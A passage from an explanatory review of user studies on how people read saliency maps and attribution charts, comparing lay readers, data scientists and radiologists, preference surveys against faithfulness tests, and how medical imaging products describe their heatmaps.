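On everyday images, Grad-CAM made almost no difference to accuracy and did no better than the map that ignored the network. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly. In the 2021 prediction experiments, however, people did worse with maps that ignored the classifier than with no maps. People can check whether a label is correct by looking at the photograph, but they need information about the classifier to predict what it will do.

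Participants could compare the photograph the network had classified with the similar photographs. In one example, the network mislabelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, as it would have if the label had been right, but three photographs of real lorikeets showed blue and orange plumage that the bee-eater lacked.

Most lay participants did not know enough about dogs to check the labels themselves, so an explanation could have been most useful here. People who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score. The small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant. When the researchers altered a dog photograph to fool the network, all the explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the maps marked a large part of the dog's body without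 picking out a feature that would identify the breed.

The results look better for maps when the mix of images is more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and recalculated accuracy using the proportions of easy, hard, correct and incorrect cases in the original collections. On everyday images, people shown only the confidence score reached 84.8 per cent, and people shown maps reached up to 88.8 per cent. A rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence, with no human involved, scored 80.8 per cent. On dog images, the same kind of rule scored 81.1 per cent, which was higher than people shown maps but lower than people shown similar photographs, who reached 82.9 per cent.

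This improvement doesn't show that people understood the maps. Participants who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. The map of the most eye-catching object made people reject more labels, but it also brought an improvement over the simple rule. That map contains no information about the network, so participants cannot have used it to work out how the network decided.

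Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on everyday images. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the six who saw similar photographs. The groups were tiny and no group worked without explanations, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the maps helped the researchers.

### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

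The effect of saliency maps on people's performance depends heavily on the task. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for images, found through a search in February 2024. Of the 47 studies that compared having maps with having none, 55.3 per cent found some benefit, 29.8 per cent found some harm and 70.2 per cent found some null result.

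The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study can have several results. For example, Müller would count a study under all three headings if maps helped people when the model was wrong, made no difference when it was right, and slowed people down in both cases. The 47 studies therefore produced 73 entries: 26 benefits, 14 costs and 33 null results. The counts also give a small benefit in one condition the same weight as a large benefit in all of them, so they don't mean that maps help about half the time.

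Many of the studies are statistically weak. Only 36 of the 68 (52.9 per cent) reported any statistical analysis of how people performed, even counting those that merely stated in words whether a difference was significant. Müller deliberately set no minimum standard of quality and did not calculate an average effect, so the review is more useful for showing which tasks tend to produce benefits.

It separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or spotting its biases, from tasks about the image, such as identifying a bird. The table gives the main results.

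| What people had to do | What the task was about | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model relies on an accidental cue | AI | Helpful |
| Learn how a model tells similar classes apart | AI | Helpful, in two studies |
| Learn why a model confuses similar classes | AI | Not helpful |
| Classify everyday objects | Image | Not helpful, except against weak comparisons |
| Classify similar breeds or species | Image | Not helpful, sometimes harmful |
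| Learn new categories, with maps as feedback | Image | Helpful |

Maps helped most when people needed to know where to look and the location was not obvious. But in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed the ages of faces and did no better with maps than without them. Müller suggests that they already knew where to look but could not work out an age from the wrinkles.

The maps helped mostly when the model was wrong in tasks about the AI, and mostly when it was right in tasks about the image. Seeing red in a strange place on a map can alert people that the model may fail on an image they find easy. In the image tasks, the map draws attention to useful evidence when the model is right, but may point to something misleading when it is wrong.

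One exception is the maps of foxes, which did not help people predict mistakes even though that task was about the AI. The boundary between the two kinds of task is also unclear. Müller classed the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues as a task about the image, but classed some other experiments in which people accepted or rejected a model's answer as tasks about the AI. She acknowledges that tasks with the same structure can end up in different groups.

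In some newer experiments, people name what they can see in the highlighted region. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap next to a photograph in which only part of the image was visible, and chose the object from four names or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for all four methods compared. This is a fair test of whether a region contains enough for a person to recognise the object. But a network may rely on a texture that means nothing to people, and a map that faithfully showed this would do badly.

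### More agreement without more accuracy

Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. For example, suppose that people accept 80 per cent of a model's correct answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones without maps, and 90 per cent and 60 per cent with them. They now accept more of the model's answers, but they are no better at telling the correct ones from the wrong ones.

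If half of the model's answers are wrong, overall accuracy stays at 65 per cent. A researcher would report a 10-point benefit from the correct answers alone and a 10-point drop from the wrong answers alone. If the model is right nine times out of ten, accuracy rises from 77 to 85 per cent, although people have learned nothing about when to doubt it. This effect could explain part of the benefit in tasks about the image.

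The opposite shift could produce a false benefit in tasks about the AI. If maps only made people more doubtful, people would correctly predict more of the model's mistakes but fewer of its correct answers. Researchers therefore need to report both rates, and compare them with those of people who saw no map, to show that a map helps people tell good answers from bad ones.

People can also adjust their agreement in the wrong direction. Müller describes an experiment by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) in which maps made participants agree more with the model when it was unsure and less when it was confident. Other participants took a map that highlighted an informative part of the picture as a sign that the answer was correct. Readers who treat a saliency map as a picture of the truth would be likely to make this mistake, but the researchers measured participants' behavior, not their beliefs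 about graphics.

The areas a map leaves uncoloured can also mislead people. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose moves, while two others made their choices worse by highlighting too few or too many positions. When a map left out an important piece, the players were liable to overlook it. Maps also took time to study, and some participants worked more slowly with them than without.

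Better-looking maps do not necessarily reduce these problems. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), also cited by Müller, found that maps highlighting sensible parts of an image could lead people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

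## Surveys of which maps people prefer and trust

Researchers who invent a new kind of saliency map often ask people which map is clearest or most accurate, or whether the new map makes them trust the model. People's comments suggest that they mostly check whether the coloured area fits the object in the picture, because they cannot check whether it fits what the model did.

### What people mean by a truthful map

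*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) reports a study in which 32 online workers each looked at ten photographs of things such as a church, a fish and a garbage truck. For each one, they first saw the sharp photograph with its label and marked the squares of a five-by-five grid that mattered most for that label. They then saw the photograph with no blur, weak blur or strong blur, together with three heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 10 how well each heatmap represented the label.

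An ordinary network produced one heatmap from the sharp photograph and another from the version on the screen. A third came from a different network, which the researchers had trained to reproduce the maps of sharp photographs from blurred versions. When the photograph on the screen was blurred, the map of the sharp photograph scored 7.83 on average. The specially trained network's map scored between 6.00 and 7.21, depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's map of the blurred photograph scored between 3.05 and 4.98. The three maps ranked in the same order when the researchers compared them with the squares people had marked.

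People gave the lowest ratings to the only map that showed how the ordinary network handled the blurred photograph. If blur makes a network rely on a tree beside the church, a faithful map will colour the tree, and these raters would have marked it down. They had reason to, because the question was about the label, not the network. The result doesn't prove that people mistake facts about the model for facts about the world, but it does show that people can rate a map as truthful because it marks where the church is.

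The raters' comments support this reading. Raters checked whether the colour fell on the object, included its important parts, stayed off other things and had the right shape. One marked a map down for giving less weight to one of the crosses on the church roof, and another praised a map that "perfectly captures the shape of the ball". A network can recognise a golf ball by its dimples and ignore its outline, but the raters would have marked down a map that showed this.

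### Two questionnaires from 2026

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared maps from three versions of an image classifier. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to fool the model. The third had adversarial training plus a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps, which makes its saliency maps smoother.

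The researchers recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience of computer vision, so the participants don't count as non-experts. Each student saw maps for 20 small pictures, 10 of clothing and 10 of animals and vehicles, without knowing which model had produced which map. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end they saw the three maps side by side and chose the one they found easiest to understand.

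The table lists the respondents' answers alongside the models' accuracy and the maps' faithfulness. The faithfulness score measures how much the model's performance drops when the researchers remove the pixels with the highest values in the map.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
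| Trust in the classification (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Model's accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Model's accuracy, animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness score, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness score, animals and vehicles | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students put more trust in classifications from the adversarially trained models, which were about ten percentage points less accurate. But these models did much better on deliberately altered pictures of animals and vehicles, classifying about 54 per cent correctly, compared with 4.8 per cent for the ordinary model. The students couldn't see either difference from the maps. If all three models classified the 20 pictures correctly, the students had no reason to trust one classification more than another.

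Faithfulness doesn't explain the ratings well. It hardly differed between the models on the clothing pictures, while the students' ratings across both sets rose by more than a point. Their comments explain more. The students called the ordinary model's maps "too noisy", complained that the adversarial ones "miss structure around the object", and praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object".

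*MorphoSHAP* builds its maps from shapes found in the photograph, such as discs and long strips, instead of single pixels. People first named a partly hidden object, then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and four heatmaps made by different methods. They were asked, "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" They could choose one or two, and were instructed to prefer maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad.

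People chose the new method in 60.1 per cent of trials, compared with 24.6 per cent for ShapBPT, which divides the picture into a tree of regions, and 15.2 per cent for Grad-CAM. These shares add up to 99.9 per cent, although there were four heatmaps and people could pick two, so it is unclear how the researchers counted the fourth map and the double choices. The preference for the new method is still too large to be explained by how the choices were counted.

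People chose the new method's maps four times as often as Grad-CAM's, but the maps did not help them identify more objects. In the naming task, they identified 89.7 per cent of objects from the regions the new method had marked and 91.7 per cent from those Grad-CAM had marked, a small gap that could be chance. A likely reason for the preference is that maps made of shapes have crisp edges that follow things in the photograph.

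The question also combines clarity and accuracy, so a participant who found a map clear but doubted its accuracy could not say so. Participants could judge whether a map was "accurate" only by comparing its colours with the labelled object, because they knew nothing about what the model had done.

### What a rater would need to know

Testing a map's faithfulness requires access to the model. *MorphoSHAP* tested it by deleting or restoring parts of ImageNet photographs and recording the model's output, and its maps did better than Grad-CAM's. The participants' preference therefore agreed with calculated faithfulness in this case. But they saw none of those tests and might have chosen the same maps if the results had been reversed.

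*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested whether a Grad-CAM patch over a signing hand was more than "a plausible-looking overlay". When the researchers deleted pixels from 200 test images in the order the maps ranked them, the model's probability for its answer fell about 2.6 times as fast as when they deleted pixels at random. When they replaced some of the network's learned weights with random ones, the maps faded to a nearly uniform field, which shows that the patch on the hand depended on what the network had learned. Someone who sees only the photograph and the patch can't run either test.

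Raters also usually see a map for only one label. *Disentangling Hallucinations* showed that a copy of the map for "dog" can appear in the map for "cat", but a person who sees only the "dog" map will find it sensible and can't discover the copy.

Plausibility is reasonable to measure if researchers call it that. For *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they thought relevant to a label such as "convex mirror". They then ranked seven heatmaps by how well each matched their own marks, which they were fully able to judge. *ConEx* gave 58 participants a task they could fail. They saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and looked for the best match among five candidates. They also said which candidates they could recognise and described those in a word or two.

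Judging explanations by their similarity to human marks causes problems. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) examines software that detects artificial pictures. The researchers combined the points where people had clicked into a "human mask" and treated the method whose map most resembled it as the best, because they expected people to understand that map most easily. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which Yang and colleagues used to predict what readers infer from a map. But a detector may well rely on faint traces in the pixels that nobody would click on, and a faithful map of those traces would rank last by this standard.

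### Liking, ability and calculation compared

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation and LIME, using self-report, performance and mathematical measures. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network, and its maps look like drawings of edges. LIME alters sections of the picture, records how the output changes, and shows the sections that mattered most.

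The researchers analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. About half had no experience of saliency maps, but their training makes it doubtful that they represent the general public. All participants read an explanation of the maps and had to pass a short comprehension test.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier would get right, and then judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust. The table gives the results, including some averages calculated from the researchers' regressions.

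| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on the seven mathematical measures | 2 | 4 | 1 |

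Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than LIME or guided backpropagation. It also led to fewer wrong judgements about photographs than LIME, but its advantage over guided backpropagation on that task could be due to chance. These advantages are small and may be partly due to how the maps were presented. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none. However, everyone also saw the original photographs above the maps. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show that any of the three methods helped.

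Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. A large difference in satisfaction is unlikely, since the confidence intervals exclude a gap of more than about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either of the other two methods. The groups should have trusted the classifier equally, because all three were judging the same one. But if people could sense which maps were more useful or more faithful, they should have reported different levels of satisfaction or of trust in the maps.

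After the explanation and two practice trials, 96 per cent of all participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier, but they then misjudged more than a third of the photographs. Baer and colleagues similarly found that people's ratings of their own understanding rose with their accuracy only when the maps were completely faithful.

These flat ratings seem to conflict with the strong preferences in the 2026 papers, probably because the studies were designed differently. People who see several maps of the same picture will notice that one is neater and choose it, even if they would have been content with any of them alone. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people ranked Grad-CAM above LIME, and suggest that ranking and rating may measure different things. For a customer who sees only one map in an app, the rating is more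 relevant.

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures, but its lead is less clear than that suggests. Only three of the measures concern faithfulness. It was best on two of these and worst on the third, which tracks how quickly the model recovers its answer as pixels are restored to a blurred picture. It also ranked first on one measure of how concise a map is and last on another.

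Kares and colleagues also checked whether these measures predicted how well people estimated accuracy. Many of the links were absent or ran in the wrong direction. One of the more consistent links was that people made better estimates with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation when a larger share of the map fell inside a box around the object. This suggests that plausible maps can be useful, but it is based on only 12 classes of photograph.

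### Simplicity, detail and density

People's reasons for trusting ordinary graphics are broadly similar. McKinley and colleagues asked 40 people in the United States to rank infographics and graphics from news outlets, scientific publications and government by how trustworthy they seemed, and to explain each ranking. Of the 37 people whose answers were usable, 31 mentioned clarity. Simple charts usually ranked high, while technical ones mostly ranked low, probably in part because people couldn't read them.

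After clarity, people's reasons varied. Eighteen mentioned the type of chart, and 12 mentioned how familiar they were with the topic. Many cared about honesty but judged it differently. One wanted to see where the data came from, while another never mentioned sources and worried about designers "hiding data". Each person tended to judge every graphic by the same few criteria. The researchers found no significant differences by age, sex, education or design experience, though with 37 people they could easily have missed some.

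A saliency map in an app might do poorly on several of these tests, since it may have no source or label and most people have never seen such a map. It might do well on clarity, if a red patch on a familiar object seems to need no explanation. McKinley and colleagues studied only the reasons people give when they stop to think, so their results may not apply to people who glance at a map on their phone.

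These surveys don't suggest that people find a map truer simply because it contains more. Bhusal and colleagues' students rated lowest the maps that spread importance over the most pixels. The two adversarially trained models produced almost equally sparse maps, but the students found the smoothed ones more informative, apparently because they showed more of the object's structure. The people who rated maps of blurred photographs complained about some patches that were too wide and others that were too narrow, though one praised maps for showing "details" and another wanted the mouthpiece of a French horn to stand out.

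Detail therefore seems to help when it belongs to the object and to hurt when it looks like noise. This better fits Fox and Scott's observation that beginners want graphics to be easy to read than their remark that beginners like dense ones. But none of these studies varied density alone. Researchers could do so by adding fine structure inside the object while keeping the outline and the total area of colour the same, and asking participants how accurately the map showed the model's reasons.

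### The case for asking people what they like

Preference surveys are useful because people will ignore a map they find confusing, however faithful it is, and only they can say whether it confuses them. Satisfaction is also a legitimate aim in a product that people choose to use. Kares and colleagues consider user studies indispensable for measuring satisfaction, and point out that mathematical measures of the same property can contradict each other. Elisha and colleagues want researchers to judge maps both by how well they answer the user's question and by how faithful they are to the model.

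This defence works best when developers have already tested the maps for faithfulness. If two maps do equally well on those tests, developers should use the one that people find clearer. The smoothed maps in Bhusal and colleagues' study come close to this case, since they were about as faithful as the other maps and the students liked them better.

Preference can't replace that test. A higher average trust rating isn't always an improvement either, because any map that makes people more confident will score higher, even when the model is wrong.

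Relying on surveys alone can also lead developers to choose the wrong map. Suppose a company is choosing between two maps for its mole app, whose model relies partly on the ruler that doctors place beside suspicious moles. One map highlights the ruler and the other highlights only the mole. Customers would probably prefer the second map and trust the app more because of it, so the company would discard the map that revealed the fault.

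## Comparisons of lay readers, domain experts and AI specialists

Customers who reject the map with the ruler do so because they don't know what the ruler means. Experts may not choose better, because different experts know different things. A dermatologist can tell whether the part of a mole that the map marks in red matters medically. A machine-learning engineer knows that a network can learn to rely on a ruler. Someone who is good at reading graphics looks for a colour key and checks whether two maps share a scale. Researchers use "novice" for people who lack any one of these kinds of knowledge, so a finding that novices misread a map doesn't show which kind they were missing.

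### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models professionally. Participants read charts of attribution scores for tabular data, not maps of images. Some charts came from SHAP and others from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so software can draw each curve directly.

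The researchers watched 11 people at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They had planted faults in the data and asked questions meant to expose these and other problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as happens when someone fills in missing values carelessly. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

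| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were too old for predicting today's incomes | 10 |
| A few single errors could not show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Many high earners had a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs recorded the same fact about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, yet participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

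Another participant noticed that the charts had different scales and called this a "cardinal sin of visualization". Many others missed it and misjudged how much each input had contributed. Readers can make the same mistake with saliency maps when the software scales each map to its own highest score, so even people with professional experience with models may misread them.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on their confidence in the charts or their willingness to deploy the model. Overall, about two thirds considered the model ready.

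Everyone had access to a tutorial, but very few could explain the axis that showed the scores. Only 5.6 per cent described it accurately for charts of single predictions, and 1.9 per cent for each of the other two types of chart. About half did not understand it at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. A customer who takes red to mean "melanoma" makes much the same mistake. The standard was strict, though, because just repeating the axis title did not count as accurate. People can also see which bar is longest without knowing what it measures.

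People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the charts and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues, who had not planned these analyses, call these last two correlations strong, but at −0.17 and −0.27 they account for only about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation. But one person with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

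A later study from Kaur's group suggests that experience changes the kind of mistake people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts about survival on the *Titanic*. The novices had some training, so they don't count as non-experts here. On ten questions, the novices were right 80.9 per cent of the time and the experts 74.2 per cent, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance.

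The novices studied the charts closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and then tended to treat the SHAP explanations as true. The experts skimmed the charts and doubted them. Several experts also blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model and that the charts had helped to reveal. Only two correctly identified where the oddities came from.

Novices preferred simple bar charts and found the complex plots "cluttered" or "noisy", while experts preferred dense plots that let them draw their own conclusions.

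### Numbers without labels

All participants in Kaur's studies had training. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava.

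The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in words, and another only announced each move ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabeled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was. The program always chose the move with the highest number. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were, and explained their rankings.

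Both the students and the workers generally ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but also thought it more intelligent. The workers had no clear preference between these two on intelligence but preferred the announcing robot on the other four qualities. One worker considered the robot with numbers intelligent because its output was incomprehensible, and a student wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence".

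The groups also wanted different things from the explanations. Students thought they could use the numbers to find and repair faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Workers liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. This is a little harsh on the students, since the numbers did determine the moves and a few students worked out how. But nobody could tell from the numbers why the program valued one move over another, which someone repairing the robot would need to know. The comments show that some people in each group had this faith, but the researchers don't report how many.

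None of the explanations was a map, so the study supports only a cautious analogy. Readers with AI training might also expect a heatmap to be more useful for finding faults than it is. But a heatmap might not impress people by looking technical, as the unlabelled numbers impressed the workers, because a red patch on a cat seems to make sense immediately. Researchers could test this by showing people the same map with and without a printed scale of scores and asking how capable the model seems.

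### Wrong explanations of birds

People who know the subject can check an explanation against the thing it describes. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this helps by having 136 people with different levels of expertise identify birds with help from an AI. It examined explanations that are wrong even when the AI's answer is right. For example, an AI may correctly identify a cerulean warbler, whose male is blue and white, but describe it as having a grey head.

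Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, and Baer and colleagues note in their review of the study that this particularly affected non-experts. This is probably because a birdwatcher can see that a description doesn't fit the bird, while a beginner may reject a right answer because its description is wrong or accept a wrong answer because it seems well explained. Morrison and Spitzer, in a short summary of the study, describe the explanations as natural language, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a saliency map that highlights the wrong area.

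Baer and colleagues describe two similar experiments. In one, wrong explanations of architectural styles made people worse at the task, both with the AI and alone afterwards. The other found similar harm with logic puzzles. All three experiments measured how often people answered correctly with the AI's help. Baer and colleagues point out that wrong explanations could have lowered accuracy by changing people's trust, without affecting how well they understood the model.

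Subject knowledge therefore helps people avoid misidentifying the bird, but it may not help them judge the model better. An ornithologist might dismiss a map that highlights a branch, even if the network does recognise warblers by the branches they sit on.

### Doctors and highlighted evidence

Two studies from 2025 asked medical experts about maps directly. In one, Carvallo and colleagues asked five experts from different specialties to each sort 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. The experts saw the model's answer, its stated probability and, in most conditions, an attention map over the words of the abstract. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been.

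The probability scored above 4 on average for every type of article. The highlighted words scored much lower, with averages between 2.09 and 2.58 when the map shaded the background of the words and between 1.57 and 1.75 when it used bars. Bars show differences in length precisely, and they removed one distortion in lay people's readings of coloured text. The doctors nevertheless found bars more frustrating than background colour (49.4 compared with 30.3 on a standard workload scale). They were least frustrated with no highlighting (27.8), perhaps because the website normally looked that way.

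These ratings don't show that the doctors misread the maps. They may have understood which words the model attended to but found this unhelpful because they could classify the article themselves. Attention weights are also a poor guide to what drives a model's output, so the doctors' low opinion may have been correct. Only five people gave the 1,000 sets of ratings, so one person's dislike of bars would have affected a fifth of them.

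Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) tested saliency maps on muscle scans in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases. Seven radiologists, mostly trainees and clinical researchers with one to nine years' experience, marked the important areas on five scans and then judged the model's saliency maps for those scans. All had used medical AI before and rated their understanding of AI as fairly high.

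None of the seven participants agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. One complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another wrote, "I disagree with what the AI is highlighting." Five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, although it had classified about 95 per cent of scans correctly in the researchers' tests.

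This reception may have been justified. The researchers tested the maps' faithfulness by blurring parts of a scan, starting with either those the map rated most important or those it rated least important. The effect on the model's prediction differed by only 0.002 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Either the maps did not show what the model relied on, or the model did not need any particular part of the scan.

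But the radiologists couldn't have known this, and they seem to have judged the maps by whether the red fell where they saw disease. Marking the scans beforehand would have encouraged this by giving each radiologist a drawing to compare with the map. Yang and colleagues' theory of belief projection would predict this behavior. Medical training makes a reader's drawing better informed about the disease, but no better informed about the model.

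The radiologists' drawings also differed. Between 48 and 97 per cent of what each radiologist marked fell within a senior radiologist's marks, which served as the standard, against about 30 per cent for the maps. But on a different measure of overlap, the maps did better than five of the seven radiologists. Some comments also suggest disagreement about what red meant. One radiologist complained that a map covered "only some of the healthy tissues", although the senior radiologist had marked diseased ones. If that radiologist expected red to show healthy muscle, then a specialist in medical images had misunderstood the map's basic colour scheme.

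### What a difference between groups can show

Specialists and lay readers differ in more than knowledge. Suppose careful readers misread 10 per cent of maps and hurried readers misread 50 per cent, whatever they know about machine learning. If 80 per cent of specialists but only 40 per cent of lay readers are careful, specialists will misread 18 per cent of maps and lay readers 34 per cent. A researcher who ignored how motivated each group was to read carefully would wrongly attribute the whole gap to expertise.

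Ehsan and colleagues dealt with some of these problems. Both groups did the same task for the same pay, were no older than 25 and had similar levels of education. Matching education matters because *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier work in which education and gender affected people's trust and which explanations they preferred. But the students had recently taken exams on the kind of program that controlled the robots, and they could also write code. The study therefore can't show whether AI knowledge, programming ability or the habits of one course made them favour numbers. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assign people to the groups at random and that familiarity with technology may also have differed between the groups.

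Expertise is also hard to verify. Naqvi and colleagues first recruited people online and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these people knew far less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study, so the researchers started again with more trusted sources.

The medical studies had no lay comparison group, so they don't show whether doctors are more sceptical than lay readers. The radiologists' distrust can't be compared directly with the more favourable ratings other people gave, because the maps, the questions and the consequences of an error were all different.

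Researchers can avoid these problems by varying what participants know. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), some participants saw the information an AI had used with its labels, while others saw it with the labels hidden, so they could not apply their everyday knowledge. Participants agreed with the AI 54.3 per cent of the time with the labels and 70.6 per cent without them. This is good evidence that people rely on an AI more when they have no views of their own about the task. It doesn't show that people with such views judged better, since agreeing less is an improvement only if the AI is wrong.

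The same approach would work for saliency maps. Researchers could randomly assign each reader one short lesson, on moles, on how networks pick up accidental cues, or on how software scales the colours, and then test everyone on the same maps.

Many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread these pictures, so even without a comparison group, it is clear that the problem is not limited to novices.

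### Which knowledge prevents which error

Knowing about graphics should help readers most with interpreting the colours, such as noticing that full red can stand for very different scores in two maps. There is little direct evidence for this, because none of these studies measured skill with graphics separately. The participant who objected to the mismatched scales fits this expectation, but is only one person.

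People who know the subject are less likely to accept a false statement about a bird or a mole. However, they can also wrongly reject a faithful map because the model used different evidence than they would. The radiologists' comments are consistent with this, although the maps they saw were too poor to test it fairly.

Knowledge of machine learning only weakly protects people from treating a sensible-looking map as proof of a sound model. The more experienced data scientists were somewhat more cautious, but the computer-vision students in Bhusal and colleagues' survey put more trust in the models with tidier maps, even though those models were less accurate on ordinary pictures.

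Lay readers may need only a little of this knowledge, depending on what they want to do. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) describes interviews with users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, who saw themselves as helping the app succeed and getting more accurate results in return. A user who knows that red marks what the model relied on, and sees red on a branch, could take another photograph with less of the branch in it. The user needs no training in ornithology or machine learning to do this, but does need to understand that the map is about the model.

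## Maps in use, and trials of words and interaction beside them

Merlin's users can learn that a map is about the model only if someone tells them, and in a working product that is the maker's job. Some makers of similar-looking heatmaps tell readers that the colours mark disease, while others say they mark what the model relied on. Researchers have also tested whether putting words, labels and controls beside maps makes the maps easier to understand.

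### What makers say the colours mean

The program Lunit INSIGHT CXR checks chest X-rays for signs of disease. In a white paper from the COVID-19 pandemic, its maker, Lunit (2020), wrote that the program "localizes consolidation via heatmap". Consolidation means that fluid or other matter has replaced the air in part of a lung. The white paper was for doctors with more X-rays than they could comfortably read, and Lunit wanted to help them diagnose patients faster and to win customers. Sectra's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, a page in an online marketplace for medical software, likewise describes the heatmaps as "location information of detected lesions". A doctor who reads this will reasonably conclude that the coloured area is diseased.

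This differs from the intended reading of a saliency map, but it may be correct for this product. A developer can train a program to locate lesions and check its results against outlines drawn by radiologists. The colours then show where the program estimates the patient's lesion to be. A Grad-CAM map over the same X-ray would show only which parts of the image counted towards a classifier's score. The two pictures can look identical, so doctors depend on the maker's description to know which kind they have.

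Lunit's program also gives an abnormality score, which Sectra describes as reflecting the probability of a lesion. Doctors should therefore take the location from the heatmap and the probability from the score. *Insight CXR*, a page by the distributor Incepto, warns doctors not to rely on the program alone when they recommend care. The warning doesn't explain the heatmap's colours.

A product's purpose can also determine whether its readers get a map. Lunit has a version for the United States that only flags X-rays with certain critical findings, so that a specialist can review them sooner. According to a copy of its regulatory record published by the software firm Innolitics, this version "is not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". The US definition of such triage and notification software, also published by Innolitics, rules out marking or highlighting a location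 in the original image. A document from the US medical regulator, the FDA, sets the same limit for Annalise Enterprise, which flags suspected bleeding in the head. A doctor doesn't need a map to decide which scan to open first, and regulators evidently treat pointing at part of an image as a different task.

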